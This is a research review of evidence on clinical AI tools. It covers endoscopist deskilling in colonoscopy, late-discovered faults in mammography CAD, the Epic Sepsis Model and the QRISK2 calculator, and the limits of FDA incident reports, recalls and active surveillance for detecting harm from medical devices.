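In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

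| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the interval around the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The Norwegian study's measure also excludes the smallest polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so any extra adenomas that doctors missed there were probably small, and the Norwegian study would not have counted them.

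The largest study is also the best designed, but it did not measure skill without AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports results from US veterans' hospitals, where 42 randomly selected facilities received AI. Their ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while ADR at 97 control facilities fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The control doctors weren't using AI, so the benefit of nearly five points can't be due to them losing skill through its use. This weakens the suggestion that such losses in control groups account for much of the benefit seen in earlier trials. It also makes it less likely that AI usually lowers overall detection, which the Polish totals might suggest.

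GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers had no record of which examinations used AI, so they couldn't tell how well doctors at the 42 facilities performed without it. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so none will be left without them for comparison.

### Do the studies conflict?

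| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Compared with | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | On AI-off days, in the first few months | Before AI | Fell by 6.0 points |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | In rooms without AI, over three years | Earlier results | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | After AI had been removed | Before AI | No significant change |
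| Dominitz and colleagues, US | Not recorded | Facilities without AI | Not measured |

Pedersen and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so a temporary lapse in attention could have shown up in Poland but disappeared in Norway once doctors there stopped using the software.

That doesn't reconcile Poland with Japan, where doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. Doctors may become less attentive in the first months and recover later, or those in Japan may have gained more skill from practice than they lost. The Polish decline may also have had little to do with AI, a possibility that is hard to dismiss because screening was suspended. No study has reproduced the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill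 only in the Polish study.

Budzyń and two co-authors call their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the paper. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who search less for polyps may be giving more attention to other tasks, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it.

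### A trial that could settle it

The plan for ACCEPT is to include about 220,000 people, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, and to compare rates of colorectal cancer and death after ten years between those examined with and without AI. The trial assigns AI by the day of the examination, so the same doctors work in both groups. Its results can show whether having AI on that day prevents cancer, but not whether using AI has made the doctors worse on the days without it.

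To find out whether using AI erodes endoscopists' own skill, researchers would need to randomise whole centres to work with or without AI for several years. They would record every endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) for at least a year beforehand. The centres with AI would then switch it off on random days, chosen after patients were booked so that staff could not schedule easier cases for those days. The main comparison would be between ADR on those days and ADR at the centres without AI in the same months, since a new season or a suspended screening programme would affect both groups.

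Randomising individual endoscopists would be cheaper, but doctors in the same clinic share habits and sometimes rooms. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a crossover trial, in which each doctor works first with AI and then without it, or the reverse. This design would work poorly if lost skill returns slowly, because the first period would affect the second.

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability would take about 820 AI-off examinations in one group and the same number of ordinary examinations in the other, if all were independent. If each endoscopist contributes 100 examinations and the correlation between two examinations by the same doctor is 0.02, the trial would need about 25 endoscopists per group, or about 100 per group to detect a fall of three points. Differences between centres would raise these numbers, and adjusting for each doctor's earlier ADR would lower them.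 The US study had 816 endoscopists, so a trial of this size is feasible.

The researchers would need to repeat the comparison every year, because a loss that appears at three months may have disappeared or doubled by the third year. They should also record withdrawal time and the size of each adenoma, to learn whether doctors are hurrying or missing growths that matter, or both. At the end, switching the AI off completely at some centres would show whether detection recovers within weeks, as it should after a lapse in attention, or only after months of practice.

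## Medical algorithms whose faults surfaced late

The dispute over colonoscopy began within four years of the Polish centres installing their software. Three other tools were in routine use for three to nine years before anyone made their faults public. One marked suspicious areas on mammograms, one predicted sepsis, and one calculated patients' risk of heart disease for family doctors.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

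Computer-aided detection (CAD) software examines a digitised mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, after promising results on test sets of mammograms. Within three years, 10% of US mammography facilities had it. Medicare and many private insurers came to cover it.

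In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in everyday practice. Ridley (2007) reported the results and the reaction to them in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The study covered 429,345 screening mammograms taken from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years and used it for an average of 18 months.

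| | 36 facilities that never adopted CAD | 7 adopters, before CAD | 7 adopters, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (women without cancer whom radiologists cleared) | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity (women with cancer whom radiologists recalled) | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

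At the facilities that adopted CAD, biopsies rose by 19.7% and specificity fell by three percentage points. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the increases in sensitivity and in cancers found could easily be. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it helped to find.

Comparison with the facilities without CAD helped rule out regression to the mean. The adopters had been recalling fewer women than other facilities, so their recall rate might have drifted up towards the average anyway. But then it should have stopped near 11.2%, and it rose to 13.2%. The women and the radiologists at the adopting facilities were also much the same before and after CAD was adopted.

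The main analysis adjusted for the women's age and breast density, the radiologists' experience and several features of the facilities, but its list of adjustments doesn't include the calendar date. If recalls were rising everywhere during those years, its estimate of CAD's effect would have included part of that rise.

A facility knows at once how many women it recalls, but it may not learn of a cancer it missed, because the woman may be diagnosed somewhere else. To measure sensitivity, Fenton's team therefore linked the mammograms to regional cancer registries and counted every breast cancer diagnosed within a year. They found 2,351, of which 156 were in women screened with CAD. Each adopting facility had about 22 of those cases on average, and its radiologists missed three or four, so no facility could have judged the software's sensitivity from its own cases. Even the full study was too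 small for a firm answer, which the researchers calculated would need about 750,000 mammograms.

The extra recalls were much easier to see. An average adopter read about 4,500 mammograms with CAD, more than enough to reveal a three-point rise in its own recall rate. All seven adopters also gave their radiologists feedback on performance at least once a year. But a facility could not tell whether the extra recalls were catching cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, which might have justified the rise.

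Several critics argued that this was happening. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, pointed to *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. DCIS made up 28.1% of the cancers found before CAD was introduced and 37.4% of those found with it. Feig regarded this as earlier detection, because he expected most DCIS to become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these growths may be too slow to ever cause trouble. Neither the rise in DCIS per 1,000 mammograms nor the fall in invasive cancers was statistically significant, so the figures can't settle the argument.

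Other critics quoted by Ridley objected to the comparison itself. Andrew Smith of Hologic, which owned the maker of the software, said that the women at the two groups of facilities differed and that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant. The changes in specificity and biopsies were significant, though those in sensitivity and cancer detection were not. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, noted that the radiologists using CAD had less experience and were still learning how to respond to its marks. But they were also less experienced before CAD was introduced, so inexperience can't explain a change at their own facilities. On learning, Fenton said that leaving out the first three months of use made no real difference and that the effect showed no sign of fading.

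Two objections were stronger. The software in the study was several years old, and the study had not measured tumour size, so it could have missed a benefit from finding invasive cancers while they were smaller. Later studies dealt with both. In 2011 Fenton and colleagues published a second analysis, of more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. Specificity again fell, though by less, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found were no smaller or less advanced with CAD. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 625,625 digital mammograms read with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same (91.6% and 91.4%), so the extra false alarms had gone but CAD still showed no benefit. These studies measured how well radiologists detected cancer, so CAD's effect on deaths from breast cancer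 remained unknown.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It is a separate product from the Epic Deterioration Index, which the Stanford study tested. The sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

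*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital by comparing its stored scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. An alert could most help patients whose sepsis doctors had been slow to treat with antibiotics, but only one flagged patient in 38 was in this group.

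Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are used differently across hospitals and departments. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them.

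Singh and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The Michigan definition was closer to the ones that US health agencies use. It counted patients who met the clinical criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but also those with a diagnosis code backed by clinical signs. Epic replied, according to TechTarget, that clinicians recognise many septic patients unaided and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early.

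Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how far the model did this. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and calculated its accuracy three times, each time counting fewer of the scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
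| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients and the model are the same in every row. The AUC falls from very good to slightly worse than guessing because the model's inputs include clinicians' actions, such as antibiotic orders. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders treatment, the score goes up. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition, so a high score often came too late to give them new information. Some of the fall may also occur because the record holds fewer test results early in a patient's stay, which would leave any model with less data.

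Another study, published in 2023, covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. If so, the model's accuracy could fall at a hospital whose patients became sicker, even if the software had not changed.

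Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, learns from each hospital's own records, and defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* compared the two versions at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
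| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at all four. It was still useful when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. However, its alerts were already live and, as in the San Diego study, could have added to the number of patients who met the definition of sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

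Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version for over five months at Boston-area hospitals without showing anyone the scores. They then graded the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 1.2% to 2.9% of 198,494 encounters, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a monitoring period could therefore see the measured AUC shift by up to 0.09 even if the model performed no differently. The timing of the scores mattered at least as much. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test.

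In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were still using the first version and 78 were using the second, Dutta and colleagues report. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first. Michigan's hospital used the first version for its alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their results.

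These studies show that the first version predicted sepsis poorly, but not that it got worse over time or harmed anyone. The figures of 0.63 and 0.76 to 0.83 come from different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis, so the gap between them is not a decline. Wong and colleagues also did not compare patients treated with and without the model. When the model misses a case, it harms the patient only if it makes care worse than it would otherwise have been, for example by falsely reassuring staff. The study of the second version was not designed to measure deaths.

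### The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Family doctors in England use the result to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2014, national guidance lowered the risk threshold for recommending statins from 20% to 10%. The company TPP built the calculator into its medical-record software, SystmOne, so that the software could fill in a patient's details automatically.

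Some of those details were wrong. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that TPP then made mistakes translating QRISK2's codes into the ones SystmOne uses. If the calculator did not recognise the code for a patient's kidney disease, for example, it would treat the patient as not having the disease and give too low a risk. A wrongly matched code could also make the risk too high. The formula itself was sound, so doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right answer, as did anyone who used the public web version.

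The fault affected scores from as early as 2009. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), TPP identified it in April 2016 and fixed it in June. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, doctors' leaders say that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, which would mean that somebody had doubts before April. Management in Practice reported that the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), heard about the fault on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. The MHRA then told TPP to disable the calculator, and said it would investigate why the tool had stayed in use for so long after problems came to light.

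MHRA (2016) described the cause as code mapping errors and said scores might have been too high or too low. It called the risk low and said only a limited number of patients were potentially affected. TPP estimated 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. This may be the number whose records needed checking rather than the number who ever had a wrong score. NHS England's letter to the practices (Geddes, *In full*) also gives a figure of about 100, for the patients an average practice might have to review. The first lists went back only to October 2015, as Pulse reported at the time, and practices had to wait for the earlier years.

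TPP expected most of the errors to be too small to change anyone's treatment. It agreed to pay practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed, up to about £1.75 million in total. NHS England ran these reviews from February to October 2017, so some patients may have waited more than a year after the repair to learn whether their treatment should change.

Neither the MHRA nor NHS England explains how TPP found the fault. A practice could have found it at any time from 2009 onwards by comparing the risk SystmOne calculated for a patient with the result of typing the same details into the web version. Any difference had to come from the software, because the patient and the formula were the same. But the practice would have needed a reason to doubt a number that looked plausible.

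The harm is much harder to establish. Practices received a new score for each patient, but it was based on the patient's current age, health and treatment. A patient who scored 8% in 2011 and 13% in 2016 might have had a wrong score the first time or might have grown older. For people already taking statins, the problem has no exact solution. Geddes explains that statins lower the cholesterol reading used in the score, so a patient who now scores below 10% might score above that without the drug. The advice was to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and to let them choose whether to stay on the statin or try a period without it.

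Death and hospital records would have been of little use for detecting the fault. Suppose that a tenth of the 270,000 patients had a true ten-year risk of 20% and went without statins because their score was too low, and that statins would have prevented a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes. The fault would then cause about 135 extra heart attacks and strokes a year across 2,600 practices, or one per practice every 19 years. The MHRA and NHS England documents contain no estimate of the real number.

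### What each discovery needed

| Tool | Time in use before the fault became public | Comparison that exposes the fault | What routine surveillance lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD in mammography | 9 years | Facilities with and without CAD, linked to cancer registries | Comparison sites, and diagnoses made after the woman had left |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 3 years | Scores from before the onset of sepsis, checked against a definition the developer had not chosen | An independent definition of the outcome, applied to scores with their times |
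| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 7 years | The same patient's risk calculated in two ways | A second calculation |

In each case the people using the tool saw nothing odd. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman seems careful, a doctor whose patient develops sepsis without an alert may not know there should have been one, and a heart risk of 8% looks as plausible as one of 12%. Surveillance that relies on users to report problems would have received few reports. For the same reason, the thyroid alert in Boston stayed silent for more than three years.

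The three checks require very different amounts of work. For QRISK2, running a few dozen invented patients with a wide range of conditions through both versions after every software update might have caught the fault in an afternoon. Checking the sepsis model took more work because somebody had to define sepsis and apply the definition to the records. But 100 sepsis cases would have been enough, since they give the AUC a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to tell 0.63 from 0.76. Michigan's hospital had that many cases in under two weeks.

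CAD was by far the hardest to judge. The answer depended on rare cancers that came to light months later, sometimes at another hospital, so no single facility could have found it. Even with the registries already running, the study was published more than four years after its last mammogram, and by then the makers had updated the software.

A chart used to detect change might have missed all three faults. CAD's effect was a jump at adoption that showed no sign of growing or fading afterwards, so a baseline taken from the first months of use would already have included the higher recall rate. The sepsis model was already inaccurate when Michigan tested it, and some of the QRISK2 errors dated back to 2009. To find faults like these, a hospital has to compare the tool with an outside standard, because the tool's own past results contain the same fault.

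## What incident reports and regulators' monitoring can show

Regulators also look for faulty medical tools, mainly by collecting reports of problems. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to replace in May 2026 with a system that also covers drugs and vaccines. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE's reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

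### From an incident to a database entry

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file reports, while individual doctors and patients can choose to. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the fault needs urgent action to protect the public.

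In January 2019 a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, a test for heart disease that uses AI. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors referred the patient for an urgent procedure. The database lists this as an injury involving an AI device, but HeartFlow investigated and found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

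Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths involved users of a home glucose meter, and neither report gave a reason to blame the meter. That meter and a laboratory system for identifying microbes account for 594 of the reports. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the makers of these two may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that their products are the worst.

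Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's own counts for the second row, 610 of 943, give 65%.) An investigator needs a date to work out which version of the software was running, and a location to tell how long the hospital had been using it.

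Incident reports often don't indicate whether AI was involved. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the standard naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI, so records for the study had to be screened by hand.

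Even the number of reports is unreliable, because a device maker can combine several events in one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these reports in *The BMJ*. The FDA said in 2019 that it was ending the practice, but continued it through exemptions that it never made public. About 11% of the summary reports were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. The study covers medical devices in general, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible to report certain malfunctions in grouped form. If a maker switched from filing 40 separate reports a year to one summary of 40 events, the number of reports would fall steeply with no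 change in safety.

### Why a slow rise in deaths produces no reports

In the worked case, about 2,550 patients with suspected sepsis die over two years, roughly 150 more than at the old rate. Even if the model caused all 150 extra deaths, the chance that it caused any particular one of the 2,550 is about 6%. About one in ten such patients died before the model was deployed, so a doctor who sees another die has no reason to file a report. If the hospital reported all 2,550 deaths anyway, the reports would not show that about 2,400 of them would have happened without the model.

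A surgical instrument that appears in the wrong place on a screen is much easier to report than a slow worsening of outcomes. The surgeon can see the error, and an injured artery is unusual enough in a sinus operation to need an explanation.

Babic and colleagues give an example of a fault that no single case can reveal. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 have it. Any one of the 70 healthy patients is compatible with the prediction, because one in five people with an 80% risk should be healthy. But the device is badly wrong, because only about 20 of the 100 should have been healthy.

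They also imagine a tool for sorting emergency patients that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors would probably not consider this a malfunction, and the manufacturer would never hear about it. If a model's benefit faded because staff stopped responding to its alerts, the decline would go unreported for the same reason.

A small number of reports therefore doesn't mean the risk is low. The database has only two reports about a platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates, but in both cases the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

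### More reports about a surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, after the system had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent announced that the software would use a machine-learning algorithm. According to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since.

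These reports describe at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, including two strokes after damage to an artery. Both stroke patients are suing, and one argues that the product was safer before the company added AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

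The number of reports rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate. But the number of operations is missing, so the rate per operation is unknown. If surgeons used the system 2,000 times a year before the change and 18,750 times a year afterwards, the rate would be 1.3 reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. If use had only doubled, the rate would have risen nearly fivefold.

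Reporting habits may have changed too. Lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to report events they would once have ignored, and a new owner may apply different reporting rules. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Even if the system became more dangerous, the AI might not be the reason. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest path between two points. If a separate part of the software tracks the instruments, the fault could be there. To find out, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version, which features were switched on, and how often similar patients had injuries without those features.

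Manufacturers often hold the best evidence. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that its device had missed an event in only one case, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each.

### What recalls add

A recall shows that a company or regulator found a fault worth correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA clearing the device.

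Many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for late recalls. The researchers' survival analysis allows for this:

| Time since clearance | Devices recalled at least once | Average increase per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 6.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 0.9 points |

First recalls become less common with time. Devices may have fewer faults after the first year, or the remaining faults may be harder to notice. A slow decline would be among the hardest to notice, and the recall data can't show how many have gone unnoticed.

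Incident reports do not seem to have preceded most recalls. Ren and colleagues searched for reports in MAUDE and for safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices in their study, 14 had a report in MAUDE, seven had only a European notice, and 22 had neither. Of all 903 devices, 851 had no MAUDE report. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some.

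The most common problem reported for the 43 recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. This kind of problem may not show up when a company tests the software by itself.

Both studies found that devices without published clinical testing were recalled more often, though the association was weak in Ren and colleagues' adjusted analysis. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't require a trial on patients.

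*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The search linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial and 12 to a published one. Only three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure.

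The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries of each device, not all of which were available. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they excluded trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no such trial. For those devices, nobody measured the effect on patients at launch, so a hospital that later sees outcomes worsen can't tell whether a benefit has faded or never existed.

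### Active surveillance with matched patients

*Active surveillance* means regularly analysing the records of everyone who receives a device instead of waiting for reports. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) tested an active surveillance system called DELTA on the Mynx, a device that seals the groin artery after doctors pass a tube through it to treat the heart. People already suspected that the Mynx caused more complications than similar devices.

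Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, describe the method, which uses a national registry of heart procedures:

1. From 15 facts about each patient and procedure, such as age, diabetes and kidney function, the software estimates the patient's chance of receiving a Mynx instead of another device. This is a *propensity score*.
2. It pairs each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same score but received another device within six months of the same date.
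3. Every quarter, it repeats the matching with the latest data and compares complications in the two groups. It raises an alert if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, after widening the interval to allow for repeated tests.

The first alerts came within 12 months. Among 73,124 Mynx patients, 1.2% had a complication involving the artery, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients (relative risk 1.59, 95% interval 1.42–1.78). The same problem appeared in a later sample of 48,992 patients.

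Majithia and colleagues then added earlier records, going back to July 2009. DELTA would have raised its alert in the third quarter of 2010, a year sooner. Doctors used the Mynx on 24,949 patients during that year.

No single hospital could have noticed the problem. The longer study covers 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, or about 74 per centre over more than four years. At the study's complication rates of 1.20% with the Mynx and 0.73% with other devices, the average centre would have had 0.9 complications among those 74 patients, compared with 0.5 if they had received other devices. Detecting the difference between those rates in a single test takes about 6,800 patients in each group.

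Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall after the first alert might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications, which seems too high. The difference between the complication rates with Mynx (1.20%) and with other devices (0.73%) amounts to only about 516 complications among all 109,857 patients, including those treated before the alert. The estimate appears to count every later complication among Mynx patients, even though many of those patients would have had one with another device.

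The matching also can't adjust for facts missing from the registry, such as exactly where the doctor punctured the artery. The registry doesn't follow patients after they leave hospital.

An alert can also result from one hospital's practices rather than from the device. *Data extraction and longitudinal trend analysis network study* used DELTA on 23,805 heart procedures at five hospitals. Patients given the Perclose closure device had about twice the usual risk of an artery complication, mainly because of high rates at one hospital. Doctors there might have used the device differently, or staff might have recorded complications more thoroughly.

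A sepsis model is harder to monitor in this way. The heart registry records which device each patient received, and doctors were using several devices in the same months. A hospital usually switches on a sepsis model for everyone, so the matched patients have to come from other hospitals, which brings all the difficulties of a staggered rollout. In addition, DELTA's running totals suit a device whose extra risk is constant. If the harm grows, the analyst would again need a separate estimate for each exposure time.

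### Monitoring rules in late 2026

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. To help with attribution, monitoring has to produce four kinds of record:

- the date each site started using the model
- a log of software versions and alert settings
- a record of which patients the model scored and what staff saw
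- outcomes for comparable patients without the model

**United States.** In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. The American Hospital Association replied with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes questions about monitoring after sale. Neither document requires anyone to keep the four records. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

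The most relevant step is a contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a speech on 18 November by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. He said ECRI would help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices over time where clinicians use them, and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals. If the participating hospitals record the device's start dates and versions, and some of them don't use it, the project could produce data suitable for judging whether the device caused a change in outcomes.

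ECRI also investigates incidents, reported by hospitals and clinicians, in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. These investigations could uncover striking faults, but like the FDA's database, they are poorly suited to detecting slow harm.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment before sale. Their makers must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the devices are in use. Hospitals must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which is much shorter than the two-year decline in the worked case. The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

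**United Kingdom.** MHRA's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance last reviewed in September 2024, makes developers legally responsible for surveillance after sale. Hospitals should help by monitoring for drift, assessing the effect of each software update, and reporting concerns to the developer and to the MHRA's Yellow Card system. Regulations that took effect in June 2025 also require makers to have a surveillance plan. The update assessments could give an investigator the version history, but the guidance doesn't call for a comparison group.

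| Source of data | Start dates | Software versions | Which patients were exposed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA incident reports | No | Hard to establish | Only those in reports | No |
| Heart registry with DELTA | Date of each procedure | Names the device | All patients in the registry | Yes |
| ECRI's project for the FDA | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
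| EU AI Act | Not specified | In the maker's documents | Logs, for at least six months | Not required |
| UK guidance | Not specified | Hospitals assess updates | Not specified | Not required |

### Targeted or universal monitoring

Studying the effect of every AI device on patients would be impractical. Detecting a rise in mortality from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for differences between hospitals, and many devices will never have that many patients. If a regulator tested 1,357 devices once a year at the usual 5% significance level and none had changed, it would still have about 68 false alarms to investigate each year.

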